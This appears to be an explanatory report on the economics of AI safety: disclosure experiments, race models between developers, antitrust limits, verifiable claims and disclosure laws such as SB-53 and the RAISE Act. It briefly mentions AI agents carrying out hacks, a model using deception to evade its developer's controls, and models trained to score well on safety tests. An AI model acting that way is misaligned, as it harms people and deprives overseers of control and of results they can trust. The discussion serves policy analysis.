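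Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons were right 15% of the time. One passage of the paper gives 15% as the lemons' error rate instead, which does not fit the paper's payoffs. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own, based on earlier studies. The pool contained three, six or nine lemons, and the researchers did not tell participants how many.

Every system had one score for accuracy in tests and another for the quality of its training data. Good systems scored high on both. All lemons had poor data, but a third of them still scored high on accuracy, much as a real model can do well on a benchmark and fail in use. Participants saw neither score with no disclosure, and only the accuracy score with partial disclosure. The researchers assigned 50 people to each of these two conditions for each number of lemons. Another 30 people had full disclosure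 and saw both scores, but only in a pool with nine lemons.

The experiment's design determines the percentages in the table. The last column shows the measured benefit of partial disclosure in a task where a participant could earn at most 300 coins.

| Lemons among ten systems | Chance that a randomly chosen system is right | Chance that a system with a high accuracy score is right | Extra earnings per task with partial disclosure |
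|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 36 coins |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 24 coins |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 8 coins (not statistically significant) |

Partial disclosure clearly helped except when lemons were very common. With three lemons, it was worth slightly more than one extra correct answer in ten. People did not delegate more often, but they chose better systems when they did. Estimates from Erlei and colleagues suggest that disclosure offset about two-thirds of the damage from doubling the number of lemons, although they write that the benefit was large enough to offset the doubling. Without scores, people earned 39 coins less per task with six lemons than with three. Accuracy scores in the six-lemon pool reduced that loss to 14 coins.

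Participants were much worse at deciding whether to use AI at all. With no or partial disclosure, someone who was right 55% of the time should have delegated every decision when there were three lemons and none when there were nine. Participants actually delegated about 60% of decisions when there were three and 33% when there were nine. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and their estimates did not improve significantly over the 30 rounds.

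Full disclosure raised earnings by 91 coins per task compared with no disclosure. But people delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, even though they could always identify a system that was right 90% of the time. This cost them 147 coins on average, nearly a fifth of what they could have expected from delegating everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish for control or lingering distrust as possible explanations, but did not test them.

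The results are good evidence that simple, truthful labels can help people choose, but weaker evidence about the market for safe AI. In the experiment, quality meant accuracy and good data, and mistakes harmed only the user. Participants learned after every decision whether the answer was right, but buyers of a credence good cannot find this out. The lemons were unusually bad, with lower accuracy than a coin toss. The labels were free and could not be false. Because prices and sellers were fixed, the experiment could not test Akerlof's main prediction, that good sellers leave the market.

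### Whether buyers pay for safety

Prices could provide more direct evidence. If buyers recognise safety and want it, a safer or independently certified system should sell for more than an otherwise similar one. The comparison is difficult because AI systems usually differ in ability and brand as well as safety.

Evidence from other markets is encouraging, but it may not carry over to AI safety. Erlei and colleagues cite experiments in which buyers paid sizeable premiums for quality that a credible third party had verified, and studies in which prominent hygiene grades drew customers to cleaner restaurants. They note that most of the evidence comes from goods that customers can judge after use and that are fairly simple to regulate. Their own experiment did not measure how much people would pay for a better system.

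Autor suggests checking indirectly for a lemons problem by looking for people who are trying to solve it, since a market with the problem should already have some. techUK reports that investors and purchasing teams ask for assurance, which fits this pattern. So do the unlimited indemnities that AI providers offer, which resemble the warranties Grossman studied. In his model, a seller offers a full warranty whether its product is good or bad, so the warranty protects the buyer but does not reveal the product's quality. Indemnities are therefore consistent with a market in which customers cannot tell which systems are safe.

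Large business customers are better placed than consumers because they can test a system on their own data and bargain over the contract. They can also spread the cost of testing over more purchases. In the lemons example, a safe sale creates a gain that is 10 more than the gain from an unsafe one, so a test that costs 5,000 is worthwhile only for a buyer that needs more than 500 copies. Small customers may also benefit from these tests if the developer sells everyone the same model.

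Even a large customer will struggle to detect rare failures. If 10,000 independent trials produce no failure, the customer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. A system that handles a million requests a day could still fail 300 times a day at that rate. A large customer's bargaining power is also of limited use if the customer does not know which safeguards to demand. Tomei and colleagues report that large companies are unsure how to measure and reduce the risks of AI, and that this uncertainty is a major barrier to adoption.

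### Harm that informed buyers ignore

Better information would not give buyers a reason to pay for other people's safety. Suppose each unsafe system in the lemons example also causes 50 of harm to outsiders. A buyer who knows a system is unsafe will still pay 40 for it, and its maker will still earn 10, but the 50 of harm will leave society 40 worse off.

Suppose that a safeguard costing 5 would prevent all that harm. It would save society ten times its cost, but it would do nothing for the buyer, who would choose a cheaper system without it. Some buyers would pay for the safeguard anyway, because they care about the people at risk or fear lawsuits and bad publicity.

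## Finding out whether competition lowers spending on safety

Competition widens the shortfall in safety spending if a developer would spend more on safety without close rivals. Most research on this question uses models of races, which show when competition would reduce safety. The behavior of real developers provides a partial check on these models.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

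A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If this exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their hostility increases. It rises with *μ*, because differences in capability then decide the race and a small cut in safety gains little.

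### Knowing how close the rivals are

The table applies the model's formulas with *μ* = 2. It shows the probability of disaster under three assumptions about what the teams know.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

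Knowledge raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak can compensate by cutting safety. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up must lower its own safety to *s* − *Δ* to draw level, and winning would then be worth *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up therefore gives up if *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*, and the leader chooses exactly that level, or full safety if its lead is larger than *e*. With enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

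The pattern has exceptions. If two teams have low enmity and capability matters little (*e* and *μ* both 0.5), the risk is 67% when all capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than to beat one.

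*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, attributes the danger of public information to two extreme assumptions in the original model, that the slightest lead guarantees victory and that only the winner's system can cause harm. Emery and colleagues let chance affect who wins. Rivals who learn that they are far apart then compete less, while those who learn that they are close compete harder. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead nearly settles the race. They also find that the risk grows if the loser's system can cause a disaster, partly because each side then relies on the other's caution.

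All these results concern what developers know about capability. Information about safety instead lets a developer learn whether rivals will match its caution. A company can let inspectors confirm that it protects its model weights without revealing how good its next model is. Tests for dangerous abilities make the two kinds of information harder to separate, because the results also show what the model can do.

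### When trust is enough

Suppose two firms each choose to be careful or fast. The table shows what a firm earns.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Firm is fast | 3 | 1 |

If a firm thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, it expects to earn 4*p* from being careful and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, from being fast. Being careful therefore earns at least as much as being fast if *p* is at least one-half. Both firms would like to be careful together, and they fail to do so only if they doubt each other. Verification can solve this problem without any penalty, because a firm that can see its rival being careful has no reason to speed up.

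If a lone fast firm earns 5 instead of 3, being fast is worth 1 + 4*p*, always 1 more than being careful. Each firm cuts corners even if it is certain that its rival won't, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 4. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, and trust alone cannot solve it. A fine of more than 1 for being fast would make being careful the better choice whatever the rival did. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed 2, so better verification allows smaller penalties.

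Retaliation can take the place of a fine if the firms meet repeatedly. Suppose each firm responds to cheating by being fast in every later round. A firm that cheats gains 1 once and then loses 3 in each round that follows, so it gains nothing overall if it values the next round at least a quarter as much as the current one. Firms can retaliate only if they notice the cheating. Askell and colleagues add that very rapid AI progress could make the race more like a single round, which would weaken the threat of retaliation.

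Researchers disagree about which payoffs describe competition in AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that this competition is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing creates risks for the racers themselves and makes opponents more likely to race, and that supporters of racing may overestimate the prize.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, even a very large catastrophe does not deter racing, because every player would suffer it and the loss cancels out of each player's decision about when to deploy. Similarly, if a possible catastrophe lowers all four payoffs in the two-firm example by 10, each firm's best choice stays the same. But the loss cancels only if a firm's choice does not affect the chance of catastrophe. If moving faster makes a catastrophe more likely, a larger potential loss gives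 the firm more reason to be careful.

### Five ways to make care more attractive

The five factors that Askell and colleagues identified in 2019 correspond to the firm's trust in its rival and the four payoffs. The table shows how they apply to the version in which the only fast firm earns 3.

| Factor | Change in the example | What could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | Evidence of how the rival behaves |
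| Shared upside | Two careful firms earn 5 each, not 4 | Customers pay more for safe systems |
| Low exposure | A lone careful firm earns 0.5, not 0 | Some customers wait for the safer product |
| Low advantage | A lone fast firm earns 2, not 3 | Fines, lawsuits or lost customers |
| Shared downside | Two fast firms earn 0.5 each, not 1 | Fines or lawsuits against both |

Any one of the four changes in payoffs lowers the value of *p* that a firm needs from one-half to one-third.

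Askell and colleagues propose four strategies that act on these factors. The first is to correct mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that companies' interests conflict more than they do. The second is for companies to collaborate on research, and the third is for them to open more of their work to outside scrutiny. They can open up in small steps, so that no company risks much before it sees how the others respond. The fourth is for governments, customers and others to reward high safety standards, for example with early access to new computing hardware. Companies would still compete in every way except by spending less on safety.

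The analysis treats cooperation as a yes-or-no choice, which Askell and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. When an agreement is vague, for example, a company's rivals have no clear way to tell whether it has cheated.

Two older schemes suggest that penalties matter. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice. Observers generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. One possible reason is the institute's agreement with a federal regulator, which can monitor the scheme and punish violations.

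### Research that also helps rivals

Developers may do too little safety research even if none of them is tempted to cut corners. Suppose a new way of testing models would cost 30 to develop and be worth 10 to each of four developers, or 40 in total. No developer would pay for it alone. If all four split the cost equally, each would pay 7.5 and come out 2.5 ahead. Yet each would prefer to pay nothing and use a method the other three had funded. The research may therefore not happen unless the developers can hold one another to an agreement or a government pays.

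Askell and colleagues suggest that developers work together on problems whose solutions many of them could use, including shared benchmarks, safety datasets and methods for proving mathematically that a system has certain properties. They acknowledge that research can be hard to separate from product plans and private code, and that sharing a system for joint study can create security risks.

Competition can also encourage safety work when paying customers benefit from it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that safety is hard to separate from product quality, and predicts that fierce competition will lead firms to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. However, it warns that firms under short-term pressure may neglect catastrophic risk.

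### How the number of firms changes the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed human ability at a wide range of tasks. Firms believe that being first is enormously valuable, and an unsafe system could cause a catastrophe. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

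When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that dropped out would still suffer any catastrophe another firm caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, says this could explain why some executives warn about AI while investing billions in it. Their companies may want common rules because these would relieve the pressure to keep up with less careful rivals. Their support for regulation could therefore be sincere even if it is self-interested.

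Limiting computing power can make AGI more dangerous in this model. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, it also makes AGI safer when it arrives, because firms put some of the extra resources into safety. A limit would then delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Above the critical number, extra resources make AGI more dangerous, so a limit helps. A regulator would need to know whether the industry is above or below this number, which depends partly on how firms value winning. Dziuda suggests policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

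In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the effect of competition from the effect of shifting harm onto others. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on how much computing power each lab devotes to research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%.

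The difference comes from how much another month of delay must reduce the hazard, measured as the sum of monthly risks, before a lab accepts it. Under a common rule, the reduction must be at least 0.25 percentage points to make up for the wait. A competing lab requires about 8.3 points: 0.25 for the wait, 0.5 because the lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 because delay lowers its chance of winning the prize.

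The risk would be 12% if the prize no longer rewarded speed but each lab still counted only a third of the danger. The risk would be 33% if the labs still competed for the prize but counted all the danger from their own research. Competition therefore explains between 39% and 91% of the gap in risk, depending on which cause one removes first.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate real risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that labs would devote half their computing power to research. The model fixes safety work at 5% of computing power, so it is better at explaining how fast labs move than how much they spend on safety. When Gan raises that share to 25% for every lab, the labs respond by racing faster, and the risk falls only to 54%.

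Openness has a different effect here than in the model by Armstrong and colleagues because labs share their discoveries, not just how far they have progressed. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

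The two 2026 models disagree about what happens when one firm slows down. The Harris School says rivals should slow down too if the firm's commitment is convincing. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down less than the firm does, or even speed up if the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab would earn anyway. In either case, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 would not slow the race in Gan's model, since it sets no limit on speed.

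Choi and colleagues find that competition can lead firms to release systems too early when being first brings an advantage, especially if rival systems rely on similar technology. But a firm may also wait too long so that it can learn from a competitor's experience.

### How developers have behaved

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.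 *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier development to work that included alignment.

The delay may do little to slow AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's forecast that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

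Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Lifland expects that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei wants the law to require, would delay it by about four months. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

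These forecasts are about time, and a developer can spend more on safety without slowing down much. The reassigned staff are therefore better evidence that a company in a close race will spend money on safety than the delay is. Investors did not seem to mind. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. A single morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have expected the delay to cost little.

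Competition for staff may even raise standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that the companies they turned down became much more interested in the practice once they heard this. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying this. Mowshowitz finds it plausible but notes that applicants may praise a practice to seem a good fit. He also objects that a company that races in order to set a good example encourages others to race.

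Other conduct suggests a race to cut safety. The Future of Life Institute found that some companies had weakened their pledges to pause, and some of those companies cited what competitors might do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* refers to a growing number of reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

A company that blames its rivals for rushed safety tests might have rushed them anyway. Following one developer over time would give better evidence than the company's own explanation. If competition lowers the developer's spending on safety, it should test its models for less time when a rival is about to release a similar one and for longer when it has a clear lead.

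### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law stops companies from agreeing to limit competition at their customers' expense, for example by fixing prices. An agreement between AI developers to release models more slowly could look like an agreement to restrict supply. A court might be suspicious of a rule like the common rule in Gan's model, which maximises the labs' joint profits, as a cartel would, and does not account for what customers lose by waiting. The public could still gain if the rule prevented a catastrophe.

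American courts have been unsympathetic to the argument that competition itself is unsafe. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

Joint research and shared testing methods are easier to defend, because companies can still compete on price, quality and release dates. Askell and colleagues recommend joint research only where it favours competition and complies with antitrust law. They cite federal guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, but the US antitrust agencies withdrew these in December 2024. Exchanging information about release plans or unreleased models is riskier because it could help companies coordinate against their customers. Also, in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, learning that a rival is close can lead a team to cut back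 on safety.

Mergers would reduce the number of racers, as Armstrong and colleagues suggest, but would also need to satisfy antitrust authorities. A speed limit set by law avoids the antitrust problem because the companies make no agreement among themselves. A delay that one company chooses alone also avoids it, although its rivals could carry on.

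## Choosing what developers should disclose and how claims can be checked

A remedy that works against one market failure may do nothing about another.

| Failure | Remedies that address it | Measures that do little |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid harm: outsiders bear the cost of accidents | Liability the developer can afford to pay, charges set in advance, approval before release | Better information for buyers |
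| Hidden quality: buyers cannot recognise a safe system | Disclosure that someone can check, certification, audits | Indemnities, which makers of good and bad systems both offer |
| Weak accountability: broken promises cost little | Precise commitments, outside monitoring, penalties | Pledges that nobody monitors |
| Racing: developers expect rivals to cut corners | Rules that bind all rivals, evidence that rivals are being careful | One company's restraint, news of how capable rivals are |

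Disclosure mainly helps when quality is hard to observe or developers are hard to hold accountable. It does not make a developer pay for harm to strangers, although a published document may become evidence in a lawsuit. The value of a disclosure depends on whether anyone can check it.

### Claims that an outsider can test

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) call a claim verifiable if it is falsifiable and people can use evidence and arguments to assess how likely it is to be true. They find that developers' claims are often too vague to assess with public information. One of their examples is a promise to act "in a way that aligns with society's interests", which almost any conduct could satisfy.

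One recommended way to check developers' claims is a method that safety engineers use in aviation, nuclear power and defence. The engineer states a claim, gathers evidence such as test results, and sets out the argument that connects the two. Others can then challenge a weak argument even if nobody disputes the evidence.

The promise "we test thoroughly" is too vague for any test result to show it to be false. The table adds the missing details for a hypothetical model.

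| Missing detail | What the developer could write |
|---|---|
| Which system | The version released on 1 March, with its safeguards on |
| Which danger | Help with producing any pathogen on a published list |
| Who tested it, and how much | A named outside laboratory made 2,000 attempts over four weeks |
| What counts as a success for the attacker | Two biologists judged every answer by a rule written before the tests |
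| What would stop the release | More than five successful attempts |
| Who can check | The laboratory keeps the full record, and a regulator may inspect it |

A regulator could now show that the developer's claim was false, for example by finding that the laboratory made only 500 attempts, that it tested an earlier version, or that six attempts succeeded.

A precise claim also makes a weak standard easier to spot. Suppose five attempts succeeded, so the developer met its own threshold. That is a success rate of 0.25%, and at that rate an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. To argue that the system is safe, the developer would therefore need further evidence, such as evidence that it blocks users after a few suspicious requests, and some reason to think that real attackers are no more skilled than the laboratory's staff. Even then, the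 claim covers only one danger, and a developer can choose to make precise claims about the dangers it handles best.

### Ten ways to support a claim

Brundage and his coauthors recommend ten mechanisms for producing or checking evidence.

| Type | Mechanism | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Third-party audits | Outsiders check private information |
| Institutional | Red-team exercises | Testers look for flaws as an attacker would |
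| Institutional | Bias and safety bounties | Outsiders earn money for reporting flaws |
| Institutional | Incident sharing | Developers learn from one another's failures |
| Software | Audit trails | Records show how a company built and ran a system |
| Software | Interpretability research | Researchers learn why a model behaves as it does |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Developers train or run models while exposing less personal data |
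| Hardware | Secure hardware | Chips protect data and models, and can prove what software they run |
| Hardware | Precise measurement of computing power | Auditors can spot computing power that a company has not accounted for |
| Hardware | Computing power for academics | Independent researchers can test claims about large models |

**Bounties** come from computer security, where companies have paid many millions of dollars for reports of software flaws. AI developers can use them now, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered rewards for ways around their safeguards against biological misuse. An unclaimed reward is good evidence that a safeguard works only if enough skilled people tried to win it. Few experts will spend three months looking for a flaw that pays $5,000, so a developer that cites an unclaimed bounty should also publish how many people took part and how long they spent.

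Incident sharing has the same problem as joint safety research, because the company that reports a failure bears the cost and its rivals benefit. Suppose a report costs the company $5 million in lost sales and saves each of four rivals $2 million. If all five companies report one failure each, every company comes out $3 million ahead, but each would gain more by staying silent while the others report. Incident sharing therefore needs enforcement or a lower cost of reporting.

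Brundage and colleagues suggest that a neutral body collect incident reports in confidence and remove the companies' names. This may work poorly at the frontier, where there are so few developers that readers could often guess which one was involved. The public AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI began, can be used for failures that reach the press, but it will not capture most near misses inside companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that documented incidents are increasing. That could reflect more failures, wider use of AI or better reporting.

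An **audit trail** for an AI system, like an aircraft's flight recorder, keeps a record that others can check later. Developers can already log code changes, training runs and a model's outputs. But in 2020 AI had no equivalent of the detailed record-keeping standards for safety-critical systems in industries like nuclear power, and developers of frontier models still largely decide which records to keep. These logs are also weak evidence if their owner can rewrite them. One partial solution is to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. In the worked case, the laboratory could publish a fingerprint of its test plan before testing began. The plan could stay secret until later, and anyone who then saw it could confirm that nobody had changed the threshold.

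**Secure hardware** can help check claims about what software a remote computer is running. A chip measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key, and the customer compares that measurement with the expected one. This could show that a cloud service is running the model it advertises rather than a cheaper one. In 2020, only general-purpose chips had the secure areas this requires. Nvidia has since built them into its AI chips, starting with the H100, so companies can now use them for large models. However, researchers have broken some secure designs, and proving that a chip is running a particular model does not show that the model is safe.

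### What developers must publish

Developers commonly release a major model with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, testing and safeguards. Many also publish the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul. Governments have begun to make these disclosures mandatory.

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | What the public sees | What the government receives |
|---|---|---|---|
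| California's SB-53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety frameworks and related risk documents | Disclosure filings and incident reports |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties began in August 2025, fines became possible in August 2026 | A summary of training content, and safety summaries where needed | Technical documents and, for the most capable models, safety frameworks, risk reports and serious incidents |

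California's SB-53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Their report on a new model must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. But the law does not require outside audits. The law firm ZwillGen lists these among the stricter provisions of an earlier bill, SB 1047, that SB-53 left out.

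Some of the most useful information goes only to the state. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), large developers must normally send California's emergency office a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries matter because a model can cause harm before its release. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public will see only anonymised summaries of these reports, starting in 2027.

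The definition of an incident is narrow. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a theft of model weights as counting only if it leads to death or injury. A thief could copy a dangerous model without triggering a report, even though a warning would be most useful then. A model's deception can count without any injury if the model uses it to evade its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

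SB-53 also bans large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) notes an exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban makes precise promises more binding, but it also gives companies a reason to avoid them. A developer that promises 2,000 tests and runs 1,500 has a legal problem, which it could probably have avoided by promising to test "as appropriate." A regulator that wants checkable claims would have to specify what a framework must contain.

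New York may be better placed to do this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes broad powers for the state's Department of Financial Services to write and enforce rules. The RAISE Act also sets a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. However, amendments signed in March 2026 cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). In the earlier example, a developer would save $70 million by breaking its safety promise, so neither state's fine for a single violation would change its decision.

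The European code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Companies can also show this by other means. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers of general-purpose models. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million. That would outweigh the $70 million saving if the company expected regulators to catch it at least a quarter of the time and impose the full fine.

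Congress could still override the state laws. A House draft from June would preempt them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

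In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over hacks that its AI agents carried out that summer. The case may show how far courts will hold companies to their public statements about safety. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* that the company misled the public and knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. The court has not ruled on these allegations.

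### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies publish. Its researchers, from Stanford and several other universities, give a company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 34 indicators cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and what effects it has.

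Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models. Seven did so, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then correct the record or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

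| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The averages make the decline since 2024 look larger than it was. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several others stricter. A company could once earn a point for a description as broad as "text generation", but it must now list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. The 2025 edition also added four companies with low scores: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI. Without them the average would be about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the fall.

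More direct evidence suggests that some companies have become less open. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Stricter indicators probably don't fully explain these drops, because IBM and Writer improved under the same ones. The number of companies that agreed to submit reports also fell sharply.

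IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose almost everything the index covers. But IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite models at about $10 million, so it may have fewer valuable secrets to protect than a frontier developer. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored higher, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

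The index scores developers on how much they disclose, whether or not it reflects well on them. A high score means outsiders have more to examine, and a developer with weak safeguards could earn one by describing them fully.

### Evidence from restaurant hygiene grades

In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Inspectors had visited restaurants before then, but customers did not see a grade, and only about a quarter of restaurants had hygiene good enough for an A.

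*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that restaurant inspection scores rose after the grade cards appeared and that customers became more sensitive to differences in hygiene. It also compared hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles with those elsewhere in California from 1995 to 1999, and concluded that grading had cut admissions by 20%. Customers moving to cleaner restaurants did not fully explain the drop, which suggested that restaurants had become cleaner. The study became a leading argument for disclosure laws.

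The 20% fall in illness did not hold up when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected more hospital data and added illnesses that doctors must report by law. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began. Suppose Los Angeles normally had 80 cases a month and the outbreak raised this to 100. A return to 80 would look like a 20% improvement compared with a region that had no outbreak, even if the cards did nothing. Ho and his coauthors also found similar apparent effects in other Southern California counties that had not changed their grading.

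The remaining evidence shows that grades change inspection scores and customers' choices. Higher scores are weaker evidence of safety than fewer illnesses would be, because restaurants may concentrate on whatever inspectors count. In an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Leslie warned of a similar risk with graded health insurers, which might change their behaviour to suit the criteria even if the criteria were not ideal. AI developers could do the same by training models to do well on a published safety test.

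Restaurants are also an easier case than AI. A government inspector checks every kitchen, customers see a single letter grade when choosing where to eat, and they are the ones who may fall ill. If the health benefit is uncertain even there, a long technical document about AI's risks to other people is unlikely to reduce those risks much through customers' choices alone. It may have more effect through regulators, journalists or large buyers.

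### Why publication is not enough

Some safety information loses its value or becomes dangerous once published. Publishing test questions about biological weapons may help people who want to build such weapons, and later models may learn the answers from the published test. SB-53 therefore lets companies remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, provided they describe and justify what they removed as far as they safely can. Outsiders can't tell whether the removed material is harmless or embarrassing to the company, so an auditor or regulator with private access has to check it.

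Companies can also overstate the need for secrecy. Eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclose how they protect model weights in enough detail to earn the index's point for that disclosure. They include Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Companies can evidently describe their security measures in general terms without revealing details that would help a thief.

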